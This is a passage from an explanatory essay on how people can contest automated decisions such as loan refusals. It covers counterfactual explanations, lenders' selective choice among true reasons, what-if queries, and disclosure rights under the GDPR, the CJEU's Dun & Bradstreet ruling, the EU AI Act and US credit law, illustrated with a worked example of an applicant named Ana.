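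One woman near Boston successfully appealed after the housing authority denied her priority status, though she told researchers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. The researchers' summary of the study, Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, concludes that an explanation of a denial was necessary for contesting it but not sufficient. Her case suggests that someone on the applicant's side must understand the explanation, but it need not be the applicant. A decision-maker that will speak only to the applicant may therefore be withholding information from the one person who could use it.

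The study also found obstacles that more information would not remove. Applicants near Boston generally had 10 days to respond to letters from the housing authority. Irula applicants lost income when they travelled to government offices, and some feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. The woman who won her appeal, an immigrant from El Salvador, said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anyone.

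Case managers also caught errors that applicants could easily have missed. One noticed that housing authority staff were demanding information from a client that state regulations did not require. Catching that mistake required knowing the regulations, because the client's own record would not have exposed it.

### Do people want to appeal?

People seem to value a right to appeal even when they have no particular error in mind. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered various protections. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

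| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | +27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | +6.8 |

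Respondents valued an appeal about as much in a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants as in one that wrongly rejects 30%. The difference fell within the margin of five percentage points that the researchers had set in advance as negligible, and within a stricter margin of three. If people valued appeals only as a way of correcting mistakes, they should have valued them more in the system that made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people may value an appeal partly as a mark of respect. They also suggest that respondents may have expected appeals to work badly in a system that made so many mistakes.

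The choices were hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort. Popularity is also a poor guide to what a decision-maker should disclose. Bias audits ranked last, but an applicant who suspects discrimination against her group needs results that only an audit or something similar can produce.

Explanations can also discourage people from appealing. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among those given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from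 2.82 to 4.22. The feeling that the court had shown respect accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust.

The release presents this as good for the legitimacy of courts. Whether it is also good for the people who lost depends on whether the rulings against them were mistaken, and the release reports no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings. An explanation that helps people contest decisions should discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against mistaken ones. If it discourages both equally, it makes people feel better about losing but doesn't help them contest mistakes.

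Ana's lender could have this effect on her without lying. If it sent her a polite letter giving her debts as the main reason, she might well decide not to appeal, and the missed payment would stay in her file.

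## Counterfactual explanations and what they leave out

A counterfactual explanation might tell Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 35,500 euros. Many researchers see such explanations as a way for people to contest decisions without learning how a model works, but that is possible only if the lender chooses to mention the right fact.

### Finding the nearest acceptable applicant

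Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in response to the EU's data protection law. Each one hypothetically changes some of the person's data and leaves the rest the same.

Ideally, the altered data should differ as little as possible from the real data. To find them, a program looks for the *x′* that minimises

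λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the person's recorded data, *x′* is the altered data, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered data, and *y′* is the output she wanted, which for Ana is a score of 50. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time to increase the penalty, and stops when the output is close enough to *y′*.

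To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the median. A change of 5,000 euros in income therefore counts as small if applicants' incomes vary widely. This measure also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

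Counterfactual explanations depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With unscaled distances, one student's counterfactual raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the scaled measure above, the counterfactuals changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades. For the two Black students among the five examples, they also changed race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. The explanations for the three white students never mentioned race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race made no difference to them, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

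They argue that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by narrowing the search for mistakes. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and she can't easily check them all. If she learns that her income was decisive, she can start with the income figure. This explanation reveals little about the company's model and nothing about other people. Huang and Grote add that counterfactuals seem to avoid the usual objections to a right to explanation, which concern cost and difficulty. A counterfactual costs little to compute, and psychological research suggests that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently.

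### Four true explanations for one refusal

Ana is 11 points short. Changing any one of her four features would have got her the loan:

| What would have had to be different | New score | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 35,500 euros instead of 30,000 | 50 | No |
| Debts of about 2,330 euros instead of 6,000 | 50 | No |
| 5.75 years at her address instead of 3 | 50 | No |
| No missed payments instead of one | 54 | Yes |

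All four statements are true. After reading any of the first three, Ana would probably conclude that she needs to earn more, owe less or wait. Only the last would prompt her to reply that she has never missed a payment.

A program that looked for the smallest change might well never produce the last one, which concerns the missed payment. Suppose the MADs are 10,000 euros for income, 5,000 euros for debts and 4 years for time at an address. The distances for the first three changes are then 0.55, 0.73 and 0.69, so the income change is the smallest. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the median and the MAD for missed payments are both zero, and the formula fails because it divides by the MAD. The software's developer then has to choose another scale, and that choice could decide whether Ana is told about the missed payment.

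Designers who want to give useful advice often also limit counterfactuals to features that a person can change. Ana can't undo a past missed payment, so a tool with this restriction would leave out the one statement she needs. The restriction can also hide discrimination, because people often can't change the features that a decision-maker shouldn't use, such as race and age. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both recourse and contesting.

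A real model can have many counterfactuals for the same person. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit dataset, a standard set of loan records with 20 features. The counterfactuals also depended on the model. When two models made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On breast cancer data, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another model of similar accuracy had no such counterfactuals.

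*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing programs produce a single family of sufficient reasons. Each statement in Ana's table gives a sufficient reason, since it names a change that would have been enough to alter the decision. None of the four changes was necessary, because any of the others would have worked instead.

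### Who chooses

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine four assumptions a decision-maker makes when it selects a few features to mention: that a person can act to change those features, that the training data show how to compare different features, that the features matter only to this decision, and that the model is stable and simple enough for the advice to hold. Most of these assumptions cause problems for recourse. For example, someone who changes jobs to raise her income may lose points for having only just started the new job.

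The assumption about comparing features also affects people who want to contest a decision. A year in a job may be equivalent to 5,000 euros of income in one lender's data and 10,000 in another's. If the incomes of Ana's fellow applicants varied half as much, with a MAD of 5,000 euros, the distance for her income change would double to 1.10, and the nearest change would be to her years at the address. She would get a different explanation even though her details, the formula and the threshold were the same.

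A lender can also choose which changes to mention to serve its own interests. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender with several interest rates, which could tell a refused applicant how she could have qualified for the loan that earns it the most. She might never learn how she could have qualified for a cheaper one. They also worry that if decision-makers mention whatever is easiest to change, people whose race decided the outcome will believe it was under their control.

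Bordt and colleagues think it matters most whether the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation. A lender that expects a complaint has reason to prefer the least revealing one, and it can provide this without lying by choosing among true statements. (A later section covers how to check for false ones.) Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no uniquely correct explanation for a complicated model, so an outsider can't object that the lender chose the wrong one.

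They expect that much of their criticism would not apply to simple models that people can read directly. Ana's lender has about the simplest model possible, and it still has four true explanations to choose from. But because the model is simple, the lender could send her the whole formula instead of choosing among them.

Explanations designed to give feasible advice can lead to the problem that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) name in their title, *Explanation Hacking*. As Huang and Grote describe it, decision-makers pick the counterfactuals that serve their own interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for contesting a decision. If an applicant would have been accepted had she been of another race, she has grounds for a challenge even if race was not the main reason. Ana's case supports them,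 since a lender that wanted her to understand her score might start with her debts and never mention the missed payment.

Barocas and colleagues would at least require decision-makers to disclose how they generate their explanations. This would take Ana's lender very little effort. If it told her that its software always leaves past payments out of the explanations, she would know to check those payments herself.

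### Behm, Yaojun and Aisha

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals on three people who have good reason to contest a decision. One is Kyle Behm, a real applicant with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs and whose case Vredenburgh also discusses. A model used his personality test results, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm would need to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If it wouldn't have, it is hard to see how he could blame the test.

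If the answer is yes, Behm still has to show that his disorder lowered his result and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant with the same disorder and test result might have no such reports, so an explanation that was valuable to Behm could be useless to them. An employer could truthfully tell Behm that he would have got the job with a doctorate, which would help neither applicant. Huang and Grote think he should be free to rely on any true counterfactual that involves an inadmissible factor, even if it doesn't describe the smallest change, provided the result depends on that factor robustly enough to justify a review.

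In an imaginary case, a hospital's model predicts that a patient named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the hospital tells him that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. He can argue that even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he is probably in the other 5%.

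The counterfactual is useful to Yaojun because it identifies the pattern he has to dispute. To dispute it, he needs to know about diet, iron, anaemia and his own condition, thalassemia, which is a lot to expect of a patient. Even if he is right that the pattern doesn't apply to him, he could still be at high risk, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. He has a good reason to ask a doctor to look again, but he hasn't shown that the prediction is wrong.

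Suppose Aisha applies for a mortgage from a bank that requires a debt-to-income ratio below 40%, and the bank records her ratio as 45% when it is actually 35%. If the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, she can work out that she already qualifies. If it mentions her savings instead, she learns nothing about the error. Mistakes like this can occur anywhere in a file, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals can guarantee that the bank will mention the right item. Huang and Grote propose that the bank ask Aisha to confirm her record and then run the application again.

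Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual narrows the search for errors. When a file contains thousands of items, it does give a person a sensible place to start, but she may check the item it mentions, find it correct and stop looking.

### An error somewhere nearby

Explanations may also help people contest decisions by exposing something absurd in a model. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much this can prove. They consider three kinds of explanation, each with a common-sense rule that it might contradict:

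- A counterfactual presents similar data that would have received the opposite decision. It can contradict the rule that very similar people should get the same decision.
- LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, tries the model on many slightly altered versions of a person's data and fits a simple linear formula to the results, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight. It can contradict the rule that, say, a higher income should never hurt an applicant.
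- Anchors finds a set of conditions that nearly always keep the decision the same for similar people. It can contradict the rule that certain facts, such as large savings, are reason enough to accept someone.

In one example, a model trained on the German Credit data refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382, which is 38 more. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight for this person. The model was a decision tree grown without limit, and it was right about only 68% of the test cases. Since 70% of the borrowers in the dataset are good risks, a lender could have been right slightly more often by accepting everyone. The example therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does in models that lenders use.

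Even a result this bizarre doesn't prove that the applicant should have got the loan. If the common-sense rule is right, and the applicant and the near-identical alternative deserve the same decision, then the model must be wrong about one of them, because it treats them differently. But it may be wrong about the alternative, in which case the refusal was correct.

An example adapted from the paper shows how. A lender accepts people whose chance of repaying is above 50%. One applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the lender refuses him. A similar person's true chance is 26%, the model estimates 52%, and the lender would accept her. Both should be refused, so the mistake is accepting her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for the other two methods. A conflict with Anchors can also show that the model makes a wrong decision about someone nearby. A conflict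 with LIME shows only that some estimated probability nearby is wrong, and the error may be too small to change any decision.

A counterfactual's closeness alone is poor evidence of an error, even in a nearby case. If the rest of her file stayed the same, Ana's lender would refuse her at an income of 35,499 euros and accept her at 35,500. Any threshold creates pairs like this, even one applied to perfectly accurate probabilities. The German Credit example is more troubling because the lender would refuse a smaller request but accept a larger one. If asking for more money never makes a borrower safer, at least one of those decisions is wrong.

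A challenge that only has to start a review can still succeed despite this result. Not every nearby error is enough, since nearly everyone could then demand a review. The strength of the evidence depends on how near the error is and what it consists of. The applicant who asked for 1,344 can point to two specific decisions that can't both be right, one of which is his own. Nobody can tell which is wrong without examining his case, and the possibility that his is wrong is serious enough to justify doing so. A LIME weight with an unexpected sign is much weaker evidence, since every nearby decision could still be correct.

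The result also covers only explanations combined with general rules of thumb, whereas Ana can combine a counterfactual with a fact. If the lender tells her that it would have accepted her with no missed payment, she needs only a bank statement recording every payment to show that the refusal was wrong by the lender's standards. The result doesn't apply to discrimination either. An applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were white has grounds for a complaint whether or not the model predicts job performance accurately.

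### Letting the decision subject ask

If the problem is that the lender chooses the counterfactual, Ana could choose it instead. Huang and Grote propose a "multi-shot" approach, in which decision subjects run a limited number of what-if queries on the model with help from a case worker. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited what-if access. The limit is needed because someone could use the answers to many queries to reconstruct the model.

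Even one query can reveal errors in the data. Ana could ask the lender to run her application with all four facts as she knows them. The result would be 54 instead of 39, so something in her file must be wrong. She wouldn't have to guess which item it was, and the same query would catch any error or combination of errors that had led to the denial. She would first need the list of features, and she would have to know her own value for each, which is easy with four features and unrealistic with several hundred.

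Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result. Yaojun's position is harder. Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker might advise him to ask how his medical conditions affect the prediction. But if his diagnosis isn't among the model's features, a counterfactual can't vary it, and he needs a person who will read his medical records.

Bordt and colleagues similarly conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. On this view, what-if queries replace the decision-maker's counterfactuals.

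Many people won't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about her own life but not which part of it matters. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have realised it could affect a personality test. A case worker who knew the law, the model and earlier complaints could ask him about his health and previous jobs, then suggest a query about the test. The decision-maker could also publish a list of the features that matter most on average. A person with only a few queries could start with the most plausible suspicion or spread her queries over different kinds of facts. Huang and Grote don't settle which is better.

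This costs money, because case workers need salaries and training, and the lender has to keep a copy of each version of its model to answer questions about old decisions. Calculating counterfactuals on the day of the decision wouldn't remove the need to keep the model, since the lender can't know in advance what Ana will ask. Huang and Grote don't say who should employ the case workers. If the lender does, its conflict of interest may affect the choice of questions instead of the choice of explanations. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty for decision-makers to give explanations in the decision subject's best interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client. A similar duty could apply to case workers.

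Testing for suspected discrimination can quickly use up a small query budget. Suppose a Black woman is refused an interview and would also be refused as a white woman or a Black man, but would get the interview as a white man. Queries that changed only her race or only her sex would still return a refusal. With *n* factors that each have two possible values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 altered combinations to try: 3 for two factors, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

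Part of this problem disappears if the decision-maker returns scores and not just a yes or no. Suppose the applicant scores 40, the threshold is 50, and the model adds 6 points for being white and 6 for being male. A query that changes either factor alone returns 46, which is still a refusal, but she can see that both factors count and that together they would take her to 52. However, exact scores also make a model easier to copy, and this method works only when the model adds up the effects of separate factors. If being white and male matters only in combination, both queries return 40 and she learns nothing. An auditor would then have to try the combinations one by one, using far more queries than a single applicant would get.

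## What the law makes decision-makers disclose

If Ana lives in Vienna, she can ask her lender for her data and an explanation of how it used that data. If she lives in Chicago, the lender has to give her the main reasons for its decision, and a credit bureau has to show her its file on her and investigate anything she disputes. Either set of rights could lead her to the false entry, depending on details such as who selects the reasons and whose records contain the mistake.

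### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with these rights at length in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a woman named only as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found her not creditworthy enough.

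CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The provision applies to decisions covered by Article 22, meaning those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

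The company went to court, arguing that it had told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at its prediction. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, so CK had to go to court herself.

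By then there were clear signs that the information she had received was wrong. It showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on a profile that rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. Even a clear explanation of the good rating could not have helped her contest that refusal.

The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's minimum was:

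- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check whether the rest of the information was accurate.

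This list would help Ana a great deal. The first item would show her the missed payment. The formula and the values (60, −18, 12 and −15) would let her work out that her score should have been 54, although she would still need the threshold to know whether 54 was enough. Her lender's formula has no intervals, but many real scorecards do, and knowing them lets an applicant check whether a correction would matter. If a lender gives the same points to every income between 28,000 and 32,000 euros, correcting an income from 29,000 to 31,000 does not change the score.

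The other people's scores would not reveal an error in Ana's file, but they would help someone in CK's position, who has reason to think the company's account of its method is false. They are also the only item on the list that intrudes on anyone else's privacy.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this CK could demand. The CJEU answered that a decision subject can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

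The CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people use their right under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest an automated decision. Someone who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't use that right properly. The court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Philosophers such as Taylor, Karlan and Kugelberg may still be correct that such a right is a mistake, even though EU law recognises it.

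Because of the word "actually", the company has to explain to CK the profile that led to the refusal, including why it differed from the result it had given her. If the company never sent her that profile, she can also demand to see it, because a profile that a company generates about a person is personal data.

The CJEU also held that a company can't satisfy the duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. But the judges cited official guidelines that don't require a company to disclose its full algorithm, so an applicant can't count on getting the expert's second item. This seems sensible for a model with thousands of parameters, but less so for Ana's lender, whose formula takes up one line and would help her more than most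 explanations of it. Under the ruling, a lender may send a formula that simple but isn't clearly required to.

For profiling like CK's, the CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. On a narrow reading, this permits a single counterfactual explanation, and Ana's lender could send the one about her income, which doesn't reveal the error. On a generous reading, "the extent to which" covers every item the model used, so the lender would have to tell Ana that each thousand euros of income adds 2 points and each missed payment takes away 15, which would amount to disclosing the formula. The judges gave this as an example of what a court might accept, and they didn't say how many variations a company must mention or who picks them.

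Ana can find the error without the explanation. The CJEU treated checking that one's own data are correct as a separate right, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1). It applies whether or not a machine made the decision. The lender normally has a month to answer her request. Once Ana has her file, she can have the entry corrected under Article 16 and contest the refusal under Article 22(3), which includes the right to have a person at the lender intervene.

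She should still ask for both, in case somebody corrects the entry before the lender answers. The explanation has to cover which of her data the lender used in the decision, so it may be her only way of learning that the file was different at the time.

### Who looks at the trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that a member state can't fix the outcome in advance like this. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, has to give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the decision subject may see, which can be all or part of the information but should not be nothing.

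Under the Austrian rule, a company could claim a trade secret and wait for the applicant to prove otherwise, which is hard to do without seeing the secret. Now the company has to show the material to a data protection authority or court that can judge the claim. The authorities' staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and EU trade secret law already has rules for handling such material in trade secret litigation. Under those rules, a court can restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group, as long as it includes at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

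Confidential review works better for some items on the expert's list than for others. An official can check other people's scores against the company's stated formula and report whether they match, without CK seeing a stranger's record. But an official who reviewed Ana's file in private would miss the error, because only Ana knows that she paid. She therefore has to see her own record, which is hard to call a trade secret anyway, since the entries are facts about her life.

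The procedure matters more for applicants with other grounds of challenge. A tenant who suspects that the lender scores her district needs the list of features, which is something a lender might well claim as secret. She could get a decision on that claim, but she might wait a long time for it. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's answer, and even then the case had to go back to Vienna. (Demands for public access to source code, as in the Spanish BOSCO case, belong to the later discussion of gaming and secrecy.)

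### When a person takes part in the decision

In CK's case, one company calculated the score and another refused her. The same court had already held in December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Otherwise the credit bureau could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

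The law may still require less disclosure when a person has a real say in the decision. If a loan officer weighs Ana's score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated. Ana would keep her right to see her data but might lose her right to an explanation of the logic.

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation took "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an officer signed it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used in critical infrastructure.

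The decision-maker then has to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Ana's lender might write that the score was decisive and that her debts and payment history had counted against her, which would probably make her wonder about the payment history. But the lender could also argue that her debts were the main element and leave out the payment history. Ana would also have to show that a formula with four terms is an "AI system", which is open to argument.

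It isn't clear whether a loan applicant could use Article 86 yet. *Article 113* of the Act makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and lists the exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so the right appears to apply already. The exceptions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and the list already exists. A court will have to decide, but her argument seems better on the wording, since the legislators postponed specific sections and did not postpone Article 86.

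The later date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. One may help people who suspect unequal treatment of groups, because it gives companies wider permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union added that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so a lender can still choose not to check.

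### Plans to change the GDPR

The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they consider abusive or excessive, or that do not exclusively serve data protection purposes. Another change would make it easier to call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract, even where a person could have made the same decision.

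The restriction on purposes could have hurt people like Ana, who want their files because they want a loan. She would have had a good argument that she was checking the accuracy of her data, which is central to data protection. Someone who suspected discrimination and wanted evidence for a lawsuit would have had a weaker case. Under existing law, neither has to give a reason for the request. The CJEU decided in 2023 that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records even though he wanted it for a possible claim against his dentist.

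None of this is law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) acknowledges that by March 2026 a first compromise among the member states had removed several of the changes that worried campaigners most, but it still calls for outright rejection. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), final talks can start only when the European Parliament has a position too. In December 2026 Ana can therefore still rely on Articles 15 and 22 as they stood when CK won her case.

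### Telling people before they ask

CK obtained everything by asking for it. The GDPR also obliges companies to tell people about automated decisions without being asked, under Article 13 when they collect data from the person and under Article 14 when they get it elsewhere. A very large fine on Uber concerns Article 13.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the Dutch authority's case against Uber in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low, and it closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated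 decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped both practices and has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

The authority fined Uber for both violations together, so the size of the fine doesn't show how seriously it took the missing information. The case does show that a company can break the law by not disclosing information, even if nobody has asked for it. That matters to a driver who doesn't know that software locked him out, because he has no reason to ask how it works. The case began when a human rights organisation submitted complaints from 171 French drivers together. Some of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed had favoured acting collectively, and here it did at least lead to an investigation.

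Advance notice would be of little use to Ana. She would learn that a model would score her application and roughly how, but the notice would come before she had a refusal to contest and would contain nothing about a missed payment.

### American reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, well before their scoring systems were called AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

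When a lender uses a scoring model, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons it gives to be factors that the model actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It need not give more than about four reasons, on the theory that a longer list would not help. It also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

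The commentary also suggests ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose Ana's lender does this, with the following averages:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 62 | −2 |
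| Debts | −18 | −15 | −3 |
| Years at address | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −3 | −12 |
| Total | 39 | 52 | −13 |

The missed payment now comes first, by a wide margin. Ana's debts caused the largest deduction, but nearly everyone has debts, and most people who pass have few missed payments. Comparing Ana with other applicants shows what is unusual about her file, and errors are often unusual. The lender's letter might use a standard phrase from Regulation B's sample form, "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", and Ana would know at once that she had none.

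So an American lender could well alert Ana to the error in its first letter, without her asking, while a European lender that chose a convenient counterfactual might not. But two features of her case make the error easy to spot. Her model has only four factors, and in a model with fifty the false entry might rank fifth and never appear in the letter. The reason she is given also contradicts something she is sure of. A reason without the figure behind it exposes an error only when the person can see that the reason itself is false. If the lender had instead recorded her income as 20,000 euros, the letter would say that her income was insufficient, and she would probably take this as a judgment on the 30,000 she really earns. The same would happen to Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the wrong debt-to-income ratio.

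A lender that uses a complex model can't refuse to explain a decision on the ground that it doesn't know its own reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complicated the model is, and that they can't just tick the nearest item on the sample form if it doesn't describe the real reason. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, as it did with dozens of other documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so a lender with an opaque model would still owe them. European law also doesn't accept a model's opacity as an excuse for failing to give reasons.

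### The right to see and dispute a file

Americans depend mostly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act to see the figures themselves. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, it must tell Ana which bureau supplied it and give her any credit score it used, with the key factors that lowered the score. She then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of her file. If she disputes the missed payment, the bureau must investigate at no charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

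That last rule puts the burden of proof on the bureau. It must remove an entry that nobody can confirm, so Ana doesn't have to prove that she paid, although her bank statement will help. The man who disputed the age of his address with SCHUFA says he had to supply the proof himself.

These rights depend on where the error is. If the bureau recorded the missed payment, Ana can find it and have it removed. If the mistake is in the lender's own records, perhaps from an earlier loan, the bureau's file may contain no error, and the Act gives her no general right to inspect the lender's records. Under the GDPR, she could ask either company for her data.

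Neither American statute obliges the lender to reconsider its refusal. Ana can clear her file and reapply, and with 54 points she will probably get the loan, but only as a new applicant. By then the interest rate may have gone up, or someone else may have bought the house she wanted. The European right to contest covers the original decision, at least where it was fully automated.

Americans who are refused something other than credit may have no federal right to be told why. Job applicants have some protection under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a consumer report before rejecting her because of it. In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for employers, in a California court. They allege that the company's evaluations are consumer reports, and that it should have told applicants about the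 evaluations and let them see and dispute the contents.

The case depends on an old definition. If the applicants win, people ranked by such software could check the information it holds about them before an employer turned them down. They could then correct a mistake while the job was still open, an earlier chance than Ana or CK had. If the applicants lose, a candidate whose profile wrongly omits a degree may never find out, since employers rarely give reasons and federal law doesn't generally require them to.

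### California

From 1 January 2027, businesses must follow the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. A business must notify people before it uses the technology on them. Afterwards, it must give anyone who asks a plain-language explanation of why it used the technology, how the technology processed their personal information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output to reach its decision.

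That standard is close to the one in CK's case. A business may include the parameters and the specific output in its account of the logic, but it can choose other ways of making the process understandable. It doesn't have to disclose trade secrets, which in Californian law means information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. It may also withhold information that would compromise its ability to do any of the following:

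- prevent, detect or investigate security incidents that affect personal information
- resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions against the business, or prosecute those responsible
- ensure people's physical safety

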